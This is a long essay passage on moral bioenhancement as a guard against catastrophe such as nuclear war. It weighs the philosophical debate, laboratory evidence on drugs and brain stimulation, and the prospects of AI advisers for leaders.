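Persson and Savulescu say that people evolved a real sense of justice but apply it mainly to their own group, and that solidarity within groups grew out of hostility between them. They cite a statistic that one young man in three in preindustrial societies died in a fight with other men. They also cite Steven Pinker's calculation that twentieth-century wars would have killed two billion people, instead of 100 million, if they had been as deadly as those of a typical tribal society.

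Anthropologists dispute figures like these. But if Pinker's are right, the death rate from war fell by about 95 percent without any drug or genetic treatment, which counts against the claim that traditional methods have failed. Persson and Savulescu accept the improvement but answer that one outbreak of violence could now end all life. Education and law may have worked very well and still not meet that much higher standard, but the same would then be true of a drug that worked very well.

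The two sides also disagree about racism. The 2008 paper cited research saying that people automatically register the race of everyone they meet, and suggested that biomedical methods might counter such tendencies. Harris answers that everyone does this but only a minority are virulent racists, so the tendency can't be very powerful, and that education, law and public disapproval have greatly reduced racism within a century. Persson and Savulescu suspect that much of this tolerance is a façade, and point to the massacres in Yugoslavia and Rwanda in the 1990s. The cited research partly supports Harris. In the experiments, which Robert Kurzban, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides published in 2001, participants sorted people by race much less after under four minutes in a setting where race did not indicate who was on whose side. The sorting therefore seems to depend on circumstances that people can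 change, though ethnic hatred may not fade as fast.

### Would better reasoning be enough?

Harris is best known in this debate for defending the freedom to do wrong, but he also thinks moral bioenhancement is the wrong priority. He would rather rely on upbringing, education and cognitive enhancement, which means improving memory, attention or reasoning without aiming at moral motives. Prejudices usually contain false beliefs, which better thinking can correct. Many disasters also come from mistakes. Harris cites the astronomer Martin Rees's warning that a global village will have "global village idiots", and kinder motives would not do much to prevent their mistakes. Faster science could also produce vaccines and ways to divert asteroids, and people die with each year of delay.

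The reply to Harris is that people often know what is right and fail to do it. Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, point out that when Harris discusses weakness of will he talks of "stiffening the sinews", which can only mean strengthening motivation. Some psychopaths know that they ought to help others but have no wish to. Persson and Savulescu accept that incompetence may be as dangerous as malice, and claim only that better motives are necessary, not that they are sufficient. By 2016 Harris was writing that the two sides were not so far apart.

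Much of the disagreement can be resolved by asking how the catastrophe would start. The false alarm of 1983 involved no wickedness, and the Soviet command needed good reasoning that night. A leader who has calculated that a first strike would be advantageous, or a biologist who wants to kill millions, may already reason well, and cognitive enhancement would make either of them more capable. *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement (2014)* denies that the two kinds of enhancement can be separated so neatly, because a person can't flourish as a thinker without certain moral goods. That may be true, but someone can be very good at growing bacteria without flourishing as a thinker, as Bruce Ivins was if the FBI was right that he mailed the 2001 anthrax letters.

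The 2008 paper concluded that scientific progress is in one respect for the worse until people have effective moral enhancement, and that speeding it up with cognitive enhancement makes this worse. In *The perils of failing to enhance*, the bioethicist Elizabeth Fenton objects that developing moral enhancement would itself take a great deal of science. Fenton argues that slowing research would leave the world with its present weapons and no remedy, while speeding it up would give dangerous people new weapons before the remedy was ready. Fenton also rejects a comparison of further progress to a lottery with a 2 percent chance of a small prize and a 1 percent chance of losing everything, because the prize looks small only to people who already live well. Those who face disease or failing crops have far more to gain, and some threats to survival, such as climate change, may need new science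 to solve.

When Harris pressed a similar point, Persson and Savulescu replied, "Why can't we have both?" Cognitive enhancement could speed up research, and part of that research could go into moral enhancement. They say they never wanted to halt the science on which their own remedy depends. *The current debate* holds that their separate reply to Fenton left this problem unanswered, and proposes enhancing cognitive and moral abilities together. Gordon and Ragonese argue in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* that the urgency counts against delaying cognitive enhancement, because any delay would also delay moral enhancement.

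Having both is a reasonable policy for research funding, but it doesn't determine which results arrive first. A method for making a virus more contagious becomes dangerous as soon as a capable person reads it, whereas a moral drug would have to pass years of trials and then reach the right people. Persson and Savulescu admit that finding and applying such techniques may take "quite possibly too much time", and in 2016 they described the path as long and difficult. So their argument gives us reason to look for a remedy, but not to expect one before the danger arrives.

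### Is a drug like a lesson?

Persson and Savulescu argue that biomedical methods could work because altruism and the sense of justice have biological roots. Identical twins resemble each other in both, and women seem on average to be more empathetic and less violent than men. They suggest making men more like women in these respects, which they think would take away nobody's freedom, since women are no less free than men. Harris later put forward a "radical feminization of men" as a better-supported alternative to moral bioenhancement, and Persson and Savulescu pointed out that they had already proposed this.

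Evidence that moral motives have biological roots does little to show that a treatment could change them. People inherit much of their height, but no pill makes an adult taller. Drugs have shifted some moral judgments in the laboratory, but those shifts were small, much less than a dependable change of character.

Critics also deny that a drug is like a lesson. A teacher gives reasons, which a growing child can increasingly question, and the child may even persuade the teacher, whereas a drug gives no reasons to dispute. *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* replies that the treatment should make people respond more strongly to good reasons for sympathy, and that a drug which clouded their judgment would not count as enhancing sympathy. This reply describes what a successful treatment would have to do, but leaves open whether anyone can make one. *Better living through chemistry* adds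 that any technology for shaping people's dispositions is much more likely to serve bad purposes than good ones, an objection that would apply even if the treatment worked perfectly.

The philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks moral bioenhancement could make the outcome worse even if the people using it meant well. A treatment would probably strengthen only some of what goes into a moral judgment, so the person might judge less well than before. For example, *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* warns that people with more empathy may treat their own group better and retaliate more harshly against outsiders. After an attack on one of the country's cities, a president treated to feel the victims' suffering more keenly might be quicker to order a counterattack.

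Persson and Savulescu accept that people tend to sympathize most with suffering they can see, and that moral action also requires sound judgment about what is best overall. They would strengthen people's sense of justice as well as their altruism. This answers Agar's point in principle, but it makes the treatment harder to develop, because a drug that only increased kindness would no longer be enough. Harris has a related worry. He regards a strong aversion to people who torture or murder as part of being moral, and he doubts that any intervention could weaken bad aversions without also weakening good ones.

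### Minds or institutions?

All of these arguments assume that the problem is people's motives. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* (Specker, Focquaert and colleagues, 2014), a review of 85 publications, reports that some critics reject this assumption because they think the world's worst problems have causes other than the moral defects of individuals. Two governments may both want peace and still build up their arsenals, since each sees the other's weapons as a threat. Making both leaders kinder would not help either of them know what the other intends. A policy of launch on warning would also give a decent president as little time to decide as a cruel one.

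Critics have made the same case about climate change, which Persson and Savulescu also count among the dangers. When the Pew Research Center surveyed 40 countries in 2015, a median of 78 percent wanted their government to sign an agreement to limit emissions, yet negotiators had failed for years to produce an adequate one. The obstacle seemed to lie somewhere between the public and the negotiations. It is easy to tell an interviewer that you support limits, and the survey did not test whether people would pay for them. But governments adopted the Paris Agreement that December without first altering anyone's brain chemistry.

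Persson and Savulescu have answered that no social structure would survive a change in the minds of most citizens. They point out that humanity would not be using up the planet's resources if most people throughout history had shared the tastes of Diogenes, the Greek philosopher who is said to have lived in a barrel. They are right that changing almost everyone would change institutions, but this gives their case little support, because changing only some people might not. Institutions can also make people safer without changing their minds. For example, American missile officers can't launch alone, whatever their characters. By 2015 Persson and Savulescu were calling their proposal cautious and placing bioenhancement alongside moral education and reforms of law and institutions.

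The critique is weaker when fewer people are needed to cause the catastrophe. Climate change takes billions of people, and an arms race takes at least two governments. But someone who releases a pathogen out of hatred may be defying every institution around them, and in that case their motive is most of the problem.

### How many people would it have to reach?

A tiny risk per person can become a large risk for everybody. Suppose a million people are capable of causing a catastrophe, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that none of them does is 0.999999 to the power of a million, or about 37 percent, so the chance that at least one does is about 63 percent. These numbers are invented, and they must be far too high for today's world, which would otherwise almost certainly have had such a catastrophe already.

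A remedy's effect depends heavily on whom it misses. The last two rows of the table show the case where the same total risk comes entirely from 1,000 of the million people, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance per year.

| Remedy | Yearly chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 63% |
| Removes 99% of the risk in everyone | 1% |
| Works perfectly, but misses a random 1% of people | 1% |
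| Works perfectly, but half of the dangerous 1,000 evade it | 39% |
| Works perfectly, but all of the dangerous 1,000 evade it | 63% |

In the last row, 99.9 percent of people have taken a perfect drug and the risk has not changed. Even a remedy that removes 99 percent of the risk leaves a 1 percent chance every year, which adds up to 63 percent over a century. The remedy would spread one year's danger over a hundred years. That would be an enormous gain, because it would leave time for other defenses, but people would still not be safe. Harris did not do this calculation, but he noticed the difficulty. His opponents say that a few malevolent people are enough to put everyone at risk, yet they promise only to reduce malevolence.

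A mild treatment for everyone might do better than expected, though. Suppose that willingness to commit mass murder follows a bell curve, and that only the most extreme person in a million would act in a given year. If a treatment moved the whole curve down by half a standard deviation (in men's height, about an inch and a half), the share of people beyond the old threshold would fall about thirteenfold. The yearly chance of catastrophe would drop from 63 percent to about 7 percent. This is perhaps the strongest argument for giving whole populations a weak treatment. It fails if the most dangerous people don't take the treatment. It also fails if they aren't just at the far end of the ordinary range, for example because they are psychotic or belong to an apocalyptic cult, and the treatment affects them differently.

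*Time* had raised that last problem against Clark's drug. Persson and Savulescu saw it too, and answered in 2008 that "safe, effective moral enhancement would be compulsory", like education and fluoride in the water. *Egalitarianism and Moral Bioenhancement*, whose author doubts that such enhancement would ever work, agrees that it would have to cover the whole of society to do what its advocates promise. Persson and Savulescu defended compulsion again in 2013, but by 2016, according to *Confronting Existential Risks With Voluntary Moral Bioenhancement* (Rakić and Ćirković, 2016), their recent writings neither advocated nor opposed it. Without compulsion, the proposal is easier to accept politically but much weaker as protection, because the same people would still refuse.

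Rakić and Ćirković want the treatment to be voluntary. They argue that illegal laboratories are so easy to hide and move that preventing attacks from them would otherwise require drastic surveillance. They hope that better motives could spare the world a choice between extinction and totalitarian rule. However, the people running these laboratories are among the least likely to volunteer for the treatment.

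A voluntary program might still protect people who refuse it, as vaccination does. In *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement*, Gibson (2020) argues that bad behavior spreads from person to person, so treating enough people could stop the spread. In the simplest model of an infection, if each case leads to two more, immunizing just over half the population makes the outbreak shrink. Gibson's most detailed example of contagious behavior is rudeness at work, which seems to spread even to colleagues who never met the original offender. Some mass murderers do come from movements that recruit. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons and killed people on the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, recruited trained scientists, and it might have been less capable if there had been fewer potential recruits. But Gibson concedes that individuals and small groups could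 still act, and would leave them to the police and counterterrorism agencies. Gibson also doubts that enough people would volunteer, since governments already struggle to keep up vaccination rates.

### A handful of leaders

The sums look very different for nuclear war, because only nine states have nuclear weapons. If each of their leaders had a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of starting a nuclear war, the total chance would be about 0.9 percent per year. A treatment that removed 99 percent of the risk in all nine would cut it to about 0.01 percent. If one leader refused, it would still fall to about 0.1 percent. If that leader accounted for half of the danger, however, it would fall only by about half, to about 0.45 percent. These numbers are as invented as the others, and they leave out people such as the officers on B-59. But everyone could know which leader had refused. Clark's plan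 to start with the powerful also only requires a claim about what these nine people might do, not about the moral defects of humanity in general.

Motives explain less of a national leader's actions than of a lone attacker's. A lone attacker can act on hatred, but a president considering a nuclear strike also has to think about what the other side will do, whether the submarines would survive and what allies expect. Changing the president's character would leave all of those pressures in place. Altering motives would do most against lone attackers, but nobody knows how to find them. Much of the danger from a national leader could remain after treatment, even though we would know whom to treat.

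## Is there a drug or brain intervention that would do it?

No known drug or form of brain stimulation makes healthy adults lastingly less willing to kill. Some change volunteers' choices in laboratory experiments for an hour or two, and the case for moral bioenhancement relies heavily on those results. The best-studied candidate is a common antidepressant.

### Serotonin and harm

Citalopram, a selective serotonin reuptake inhibitor (SSRI), makes nerve cells reabsorb serotonin more slowly, so the serotonin acts for longer. Siegel and Crockett (2013), in *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior*, suggest that serotonin helps people hold back when they expect something bad to happen, and that picturing harm to another person triggers the same restraint.

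The psychologist Molly Crockett and colleagues tested citalopram in 2010 on 24 healthy volunteers, according to NEJM Clinician. Each volunteer took citalopram, a placebo and a comparison drug on different occasions without knowing which was which. They judged dilemmas such as whether to push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save five others. On citalopram they were less willing to approve of killing one person to save many, but only when the killing was emotionally vivid. They also played a game in which one player proposes how to split money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. On citalopram they rejected fewer unfair offers.

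It's hard to say whether either change would be good in a head of government. Someone who won't kill an innocent person to save many might be slower to order a first strike, but also slower to have a hijacked airliner shot down on its way to a city. Rejecting an unfair offer is a small act of retaliation, since the player gives up money to punish the other. A leader less inclined to retaliate would be safer during a false alarm but also less frightening to an aggressor. The more serious problem is that the drug hardly changed the moral judgments of volunteers who scored low on empathy, according to Siegel and Crockett. If leaders respond the same way, it would have the least effect on those with little empathy, who are the ones we worry about most.

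The larger experiment used real, painful electric shocks. In *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015) gave 89 volunteers one 30 mg dose of citalopram or a placebo. The volunteers then made 172 choices between more money and fewer shocks, either for themselves or for an anonymous stranger. Those on placebo were willing to give up 44 pence to spare the stranger each shock. Those on citalopram were willing to give up 73 pence, and they chose to deliver about 35 fewer shocks to the stranger over the whole experiment.

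The statistics imply a shift of roughly half a standard deviation, which is large for one pill. If everyone's willingness to commit mass murder fell by that much, the number of people at the most dangerous extreme would fall by a factor of about 13, by the calculation in the previous section. But the price people put on a mild shock is a poor measure of their willingness to commit mass murder, and the 2010 result suggests that people at that extreme would change least. Effects found in experiments of this size also tend to shrink when researchers repeat the experiments.

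Citalopram increased people's reluctance to shock themselves just as much as their reluctance to shock others. The amount they would give up to avoid each shock to themselves rose from 35 to 60 pence. Crockett and colleagues therefore think the drug changes how people weigh bad outcomes against good ones in general, rather than how they feel about others. That looks more like caution than compassion. Caution usually counts against starting a war, but a leader convinced that missiles are about to launch may see striking first as the cautious choice.

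In a parallel experiment, 86 volunteers took either a placebo or levodopa, a Parkinson's drug that the body turns into dopamine. People normally demand more money to hurt a stranger than to hurt themselves. Levodopa removed that difference, and the volunteers who took it gave the stranger about ten more shocks than those who took the placebo. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on citalopram, but it suggests that a leader's ordinary medicine could worsen their moral choices.

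Longer treatment has had less effect. In *Impressions about harm are formed rapidly and then refined, modulated by serotonin*, Moutoussis, Barnby and colleagues (2024) gave 74 healthy adults citalopram or a placebo for a week and asked them whether partners who split money unfairly meant to harm them. The researchers had predicted that citalopram would lead people to see kinder motives, but it didn't. This doesn't refute the shock experiment, which measured something else. It matters for nuclear war because misreading a rival's intentions could start one.

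Studies of SSRIs and violence outside the laboratory have had conflicting results. *Nutrition is Associated with Violent and Criminal Behaviors* describes one study in which aggression fell by 51 percent among men with violent convictions who took the drugs for three months, and another that found a higher risk of violent crime during treatment. The first had no placebo group. In the second, people may have started the drugs because they were already getting worse.

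A drug that only calms people, which is how the newspapers understood Clark's proposal, looks no better. Earlier research found that the anti-anxiety drug lorazepam made people more willing to endorse harmful actions in moral dilemmas. Martinez, Wei and colleagues (2025) gave 81 volunteers a small dose on one day and a placebo on another, and found no significant change in their moral attitudes or judgments (*Acute lorazepam administration does not significantly affect moral attitudes or judgments*). A calming drug may remove some of the anxiety that stops people from doing harm.

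### Oxytocin and trust

Oxytocin is a hormone that helps to trigger childbirth and the release of breast milk, and it promotes bonding in some animals. In 2005 Michael Kosfeld, Ernst Fehr and colleagues gave men a nasal spray of oxytocin or placebo before a trust game. In the game, an investor decides how much money to send to a stranger, the experimenters triple it, and the stranger decides how much, if any, to send back. Of the 29 investors who had oxytocin, 45 percent sent everything they could, compared with 21 percent of the 29 who had placebo. Oxytocin did not make the strangers return more. This is a major limitation if the aim is peace between rivals, who need each other to be trustworthy at least as much as trusting.

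The finding became famous and then did badly in replications. *Oxytocin—a social peptide?* notes that six studies had failed to repeat it by 2015. Lane, Mikolajczak and colleagues (2015), in *Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust*, failed twice to reproduce a very large effect on people's willingness to leave confidential information in an open envelope. It is also unclear how much of the spray reaches the brain. Nave, Camerer and McCullough (2015), in *Does Oxytocin Increase Trust in Humans?*, knew of only one experiment that had found a rise in oxytocin in the fluid around the human brain and spinal cord. Three people received the spray in that experiment, and the rise appeared after 75 minutes, whereas most researchers assume that the spray affects behavior after about 45 minutes.

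Fehr then joined a much larger test with 677 men. *Oxytocin and Trust* (Declerck, Boone and colleagues, 2020) concluded that oxytocin does not raise trust across all people and situations, but found a hint of an effect in distrustful men who played anonymously. In August 2026, *Oxytocin increases trust in men low in dispositional trust* (Vogt, Bengart and colleagues), a follow-up with 359 such men, confirmed the effect and reported that oxytocin raised the amount they sent by about 15 percent.

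Kroll and colleagues (2026) got a different result in the other large recent study. They tested 211 people and pooled the data with results from 321 people in the 2020 experiment. They found that any effect on trust was too small to interest most laboratories, and saw no sign that it depended on how trusting people were to begin with. Both studies could be right if oxytocin works only on distrustful men who never meet the other player. In that case, it probably wouldn't work on leaders who know each other from summits or hotline calls.

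Even a drug that reliably increased trust might not be desirable. *Trust Games and Beyond* describes a 2008 experiment in which investors learned partway through that about half of their partners had sent nothing back. Investors given a placebo became less trusting, as they should have, but those given oxytocin did not. A president given oxytocin might keep trusting a government that had just broken a treaty.

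Oxytocin may also favor one's own side. The psychologist Carsten De Dreu and colleagues reported in 2010 that men who had taken it gave more to their own group and were more willing to act against a rival group when it posed a threat. In 2011 they reported that Dutch men on oxytocin were less willing to sacrifice a person with a Dutch name than one with a foreign name in imagined emergencies. *The Role of Oxytocin and Vasopressin in People with Borderline Personality Disorder* cites a meta-analysis in which oxytocin raised trust within groups but not trust in outsiders. De Dreu's samples were small compared with those of the later trust studies, so these results deserve the same suspicion. If they are right, oxytocin would be a poor choice for a leader who has to think about the people on the other side.

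### Propranolol, psychedelics and electric currents

Propranolol lowers blood pressure by blocking some effects of adrenaline and noradrenaline, and it also reduces the physical symptoms of fear. In 2012, Sylvia Terbeck and colleagues gave 36 white volunteers either a single dose or a placebo. The volunteers then took the implicit association test, which measures how quickly people pair faces of different races with pleasant and unpleasant words. The usual bias against black faces disappeared on propranolol, but the volunteers' stated attitudes stayed the same.

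This result is striking, but the sample was small and no large replication seems to have followed. A person's score on the test can also vary from one occasion to the next. Martinez and colleagues, who used a version about morality, put the correlation between a person's scores on two occasions at only 0.5 to 0.6. A bias on the test also may not affect decisions. When Moutoussis and colleagues showed players photographs of black and white partners, race made no detectable difference to how most players judged the partners' motives. Nobody has shown that propranolol makes people treat a foreign population better.

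Classic psychedelics such as LSD and psilocybin mainly stimulate one type of serotonin receptor and temporarily change how brain regions communicate. *Psychedelics as moral bioenhancers*, the plan for a review of the ethical arguments, points out that some societies have used them for millennia, usually alongside spiritual practices, to cultivate qualities that most people would call moral. The experimental evidence is more limited. In a 2017 experiment, Thomas Pokorny and colleagues gave psilocybin to 32 healthy people and found that it increased their emotional empathy but did not change their answers to moral dilemmas. It is also very hard to compare psychedelics fairly with a placebo, because people nearly always know whether they have taken one.

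The practices around the drug may matter more than the drug. The cult Aum Shinrikyo made its own LSD and gave it to followers in initiation rites.

Brain stimulation no longer requires Delgado's implanted electrodes. The most common method passes a weak current through the scalp. In 2018, Olivia Choy and colleagues stimulated the front of the brain for 20 minutes in a study of 81 adults, some of whom got a sham treatment. A day later, those who had received the real current said they would be less likely to commit an assault in an imagined scenario. In a 2013 experiment with 63 women, Christian Ruff and colleagues stimulated a nearby region. The current made the women share more money when their partner could punish them and less when there was no threat of punishment. *Neuroanatomy and Neurophysiology of the Corrupt-Prone Brain* (2026) cites experiments in which stimulation changed people's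 resistance to bribes as evidence that moral behavior can be modified. It probably can, but Ruff's result shows that the same current can improve behavior in one setting and worsen it in another.

### Staying awake

Drugs for alertness are different because nobody claims they improve character. They are also the drugs a leader is most likely to take in a crisis, when officials may go days with little sleep.

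Stimulants restore some of the abilities lost to sleep deprivation better than others. William Killgore and colleagues kept volunteers awake for about two days, then gave them caffeine, dextroamphetamine, modafinil or a placebo. All three drugs made the volunteers more alert, but none stopped them from favoring risky decks of cards in a gambling task. Joseph Baranski and Ross Pigeau found in 1997 that people who took modafinil during 64 hours without sleep became overconfident about how well they were performing, most clearly two to four hours after a dose. Amphetamine did not have that effect in their experiment. An exhausted leader who feels sharp may be less likely to ask someone to check their reasoning than one who feels tired.

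Rested people may not gain much either. In a 2023 study, Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues gave 40 volunteers modafinil, methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine and a placebo, each on a different day, and asked them to fill a virtual knapsack with the most valuable items that would fit. The volunteers put in more effort on the drugs but made worse choices, and those who had scored above average on the placebo tended to fall below average.

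In a well-known military case from April 2002, two American pilots in Afghanistan mistook a Canadian training exercise for enemy fire, and one of them dropped a bomb that killed four soldiers. Their lawyers blamed the amphetamines that the Air Force supplied for long missions. The Air Force rejected that explanation, and nobody can tell what the pilots would have done without the pills. It is just as hard to tell whether drugs changed Anthony Eden's conduct over Suez. A tablet taken after a missile warning in the middle of the night would hardly matter, since the leader would have to decide long before it took full effect.

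### From a laboratory to a launch order

Even the best of these experiments tested choices very different from a decision about nuclear weapons. Crockett's volunteers chose between small sums of money and shocks they knew were tolerable. They had no advisers or rivals, and no lives were at stake. Many such experiments use students or other young adults, and the main oxytocin studies tested only men. National leaders are mostly old, many already take other medicines, and all have come through a selection process that Clark thought rewarded toughness.

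*Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference* (2025) reports that people showed extra concern for a stranger's pain when they were trying to gain money, but not when they were trying to avoid losing it. Oxytocin restored that concern, but only 46 people took it. A leader considering a nuclear strike is usually trying to avoid a loss, such as defeat or the end of the regime, so experiments about gains may test the wrong situation.

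Most of these studies also tested a single dose, whereas a leader would need treatment for years. The brain adapts to drugs, so their effects can change over time. *Chronic escitalopram in healthy volunteers* reports that 32 volunteers who took an SSRI for at least three weeks were less sensitive to rewards and punishments in learning tasks than 34 who took a placebo. Nobody knows how ten years of treatment would affect a leader's ability to notice that a policy is failing. Specker and colleagues found that the publications they reviewed paid remarkably little attention to safety and side effects, and that many overestimated what the science could do.

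The hardest problem in applying experimental results to mass killing is that decisions to commit it are rare. An experiment can show that a group's average choice has moved a little, but that is almost no evidence about whether one unusual person will do, once in a career, something that nearly everyone else would never do.

### When a good trait does harm

If a treatment did reliably increase a leader's empathy for the country's own citizens, it would help in many crises. A president tempted to bomb a rival's missile sites would picture more vividly what retaliation would do at home, and would be more willing to accept an embarrassing compromise.

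Now suppose that intelligence officers estimate a 10 percent chance of a surprise attack that would kill 10 million citizens. Striking first would halve the expected deaths from an attack but would certainly kill 20 million foreigners. On these invented numbers, striking first saves half a million citizens on average, so it appeals only to a leader who values one citizen above forty foreigners. Greater empathy for citizens moves the leader toward that threshold. The treatment that made war less likely in the first crisis therefore makes it more likely in this one, even though the leader's character is the same.

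Equal empathy for everyone would avoid this problem, but no experiment has produced it. Harm aversion has a similar weakness. Harris and Sarah Chan asked whether Jasper Schuringa would have tackled the airliner bomber if a drug had made him averse to harming people. *Normal Human Variation* replies that the evidence at the time concerned harm to innocent people in imagined dilemmas, so it gave no reason to expect reluctance to stop an attacker. That is a fair answer about Schuringa, but it is harder to apply to a nuclear strike, which stops an attacker by killing innocent people.

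The philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *Better living through chemistry*, thinks such cases reveal a mistake in the idea of a moral drug. Sedative gas can stop an assault without morally improving the attacker. Changing feelings is not enough either. Whiskey can give someone the courage to do the right thing, and ecstasy can make people compassionate, but those feelings will lead them astray in other situations. On many accounts, acting morally means responding to the reasons for an action, so that a person would act differently if the reasons were different. Sparrow doubts that a drug could make us love only what deserves love.

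Sparrow's standard matters in practice as well as in philosophy, even to someone who only wants to prevent a nuclear war and doesn't care about the president's reasons. A leader whose restraint doesn't depend on reasons will also hold back in crises where restraint is wrong, and nobody can predict which crisis is coming.

Thomas Douglas had already described a more modest kind of treatment in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation* (2011). His example is a judge from a racist background who knows that old emotional reactions still make him harsher toward black defendants. A drug could weaken those reactions, which interfere with both sympathy and reasoning. The judge could then respond better to the reasons in each case, and the drug would not have to supply good motives. Harris had objected that racism rests on false beliefs, which call for education. Douglas answers that painkillers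 work without curing the cause of the pain, and that people can lose a fear of spiders without first learning that spiders are harmless.

This seems right about the judge, and it answers much of Sparrow's objection. The argument is less helpful for nuclear decisions. The judge knows which emotion is distorting his judgment, and that emotion distorts it in every trial. A president's fear during a missile alert might be panic over a software fault or the correct response to a real attack, and the same is true of anger and suspicion. The best emotion to target may be something like the humiliation of a leader who is losing a war, because it rarely improves judgment, but nobody has a drug for it. Douglas didn't claim that the argument had great practical importance, partly because few people might want such a treatment.

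### What a trial would have to measure

If a few hundred senior officials and military officers volunteered to test a promising drug, the trial would have to put them through realistic simulated crises over several years, with some on placebo. It would need to score their judgment in situations that call for opposite responses, including false alarms, ambiguous exercises and real attacks. Asking them whether they felt kinder would be useless. A drug that made people refuse every launch would do well on the false alarms but destroy deterrence. The researchers would also need to record how much weight participants gave to foreign lives, whether their confidence matched their accuracy, and whether they still listened to dissent. They would have to monitor side effects, including the effects of stopping the drug suddenly.

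Keeping the officials from guessing their treatment would be difficult. In the week-long citalopram study, 25 of the 42 people on the drug noticed effects and guessed correctly that they were taking it. Officials who know the pill is supposed to produce restraint may act restrained because they expect to, especially in a simulation where restraint carries no risk.

The simulations would still be a substitute for the outcome that matters, and substitutes can mislead. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats predicted sudden death. The drugs did suppress them, but doctors could also count deaths, and a large trial showed that patients who took either of two of the drugs died more often than those on placebo.

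Nobody could run such a trial on nuclear leaders, even setting aside the ethics. Suppose again that each of nine leaders has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of starting a nuclear war, and that a treatment halves it. By the usual statistical standards, a trial would need about 47,000 years of leadership in each of two groups to detect the difference. With nine leaders at a time, that would take more than 10,000 years, and the researchers would have to observe about 70 nuclear wars. Fifty years without a nuclear war would be only weak evidence that the treatment worked. If all nine leaders received it for that long, the chance of seeing no war would be about 80 percent if it worked and 64 percent if it did nothing.

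## Could an AI adviser help leaders decide better?

An AI adviser would change only what the leader sees, hears or has to answer before deciding, not the leader's brain. That makes the adviser easier to test than a drug, since engineers can run it on thousands of recorded or invented alarms. Testing whether leaders decide better with an adviser is much harder.

Leaders already use decision aids. The American president has the Black Book, a binder of reference material for making nuclear decisions under time pressure. In a background paper for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT, imagines improving it in small steps. The same pages might move to a tablet, then gain three-dimensional displays and links to databases. Later the software might predict what the president is trying to find out, and finally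 recommend courses of action with their pros and cons. It is hard to say at which step the binder becomes an adviser. Long thinks each step is potentially reasonable but probably adds risk, because researchers understand so little about how human judgment interacts with advanced AI.

### What it could do in a crisis

Checking a warning is the most straightforward use. American early warning systems already combine infrared and radar data with a good deal of automation. Long suggests that AI could also compare an alert with records of past launches and with intelligence about the other side's readiness and patrols. Petrov made a similar comparison in his head in 1983. Long expects the added risk of an AI false alarm to be modest compared with the risk in the present system. This is a judgment, and the added risk would be hard to measure because the software would have many test launches and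 false alarms to learn from but no nuclear attack.

An AI adviser could also argue the opponent's case. McDermott wants leaders to appoint someone to do this, but an official who does it well may annoy the leader and hurt their own career, a risk that software doesn't face. During Able Archer, an AI adviser might have described how the exercise looked to Soviet leaders, though its description would have been a guess.

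Some people want an AI adviser to forecast what the opponent will do. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Peters (2026) imagines American planners considering a conventional attack on a Chinese naval base on Hainan island. A model of China's leaders gives a 68 percent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20 percent chance of no response, a 10 percent chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2 percent chance of one on Hawaii. Peters invented these numbers as an illustration. Real forecasts would look just as precise, but nobody could check them, because there is no series of similar attacks to compare them with. They would still be useful if they made planners notice that they were accepting a risk of nuclear war like the one in this example, roughly one in eight.

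An AI adviser might help most by giving the president more time to think. It could collect the status of every sensor in seconds, which would leave more of the warning window for the decision. It could also show the president the consequences of waiting, such as whether enough submarines would survive to retaliate if the attack were real.

### Recommend, question or flag

*The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) presents the best-known design for a machine that gives moral advice. The design is based on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an otherwise ordinary person who knows every nonmoral fact, pictures all of them at once, has no personal stake or passions, and judges consistently. Users tell the software what they value or answer questions that let it infer their values. It then gathers the facts and ranks the options by how well they fit those values.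 Most of the examples are everyday choices, such as finding a restaurant that treats animals decently, but one concerns officials choosing quarantine measures in an epidemic.

This adviser could apply different moral standards to different users, so a utilitarian and a Catholic could get different advice on the same question. But experts would build in some basic "moral filters" so that nobody could use the adviser to plan a murder.

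The filters are a problem for decisions about nuclear weapons. Giubilini and Savulescu suggest programming the adviser not to recommend killing, and they want users to know that it cannot advise on how and when to kill. They accept this limit because such cases are rare in everyday life, and they hope later versions could recognize exceptions. A president deciding whether to retaliate faces such an exception. With the filters on, the adviser would either give no advice on a launch or always oppose it. Without them, it would serve whatever values the president put in, so a leader who cares more about the regime's survival than about millions of foreigners would get better advice on how to act on that priority. This design could therefore correct mistakes, but it would do little to prevent a calculated attack.

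In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara and Deckers (2019) propose a machine that mainly asks questions. When the user offers a tentative answer to a moral problem, the assistant asks what facts support it, what the key words mean and whether the conclusion follows. The user then defends or revises the answer. In *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara (2021) objects that people who receive recommendations only have to accept or reject them. They need not understand how the advice follows from their values, so without the machine they would go on deciding as before. The philosopher Sven Nyholm, quoted in *Limitations of Computational Morality*, similarly says that it is easier to act as if one had some special intelligence by using AI than to become more intelligent.

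That matters less for a president than for a student, because preventing a nuclear war is more important than whether the president learns from the recommendation. For a president, questions are useful mainly because they can expose a weak assumption without supplying another conclusion. Lara also wants the assistant to train cognitive empathy, the ability to work out what another person thinks and feels without necessarily wishing them well. Leaders need this to understand a rival in a crisis, although it would also help a leader exploit the rival's fears.

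According to *AI Moral Enhancement*, the assistant would do more than ask questions. It would also make users aware of their personal limitations, advise them on carrying out decisions and judge whether their views were ethically plausible. It would monitor the user's body, mental state and surroundings, and warn of anything likely to impair a decision. If a president agreed to wear the sensors, these warnings might be the most useful feature when the president was exhausted or drunk.

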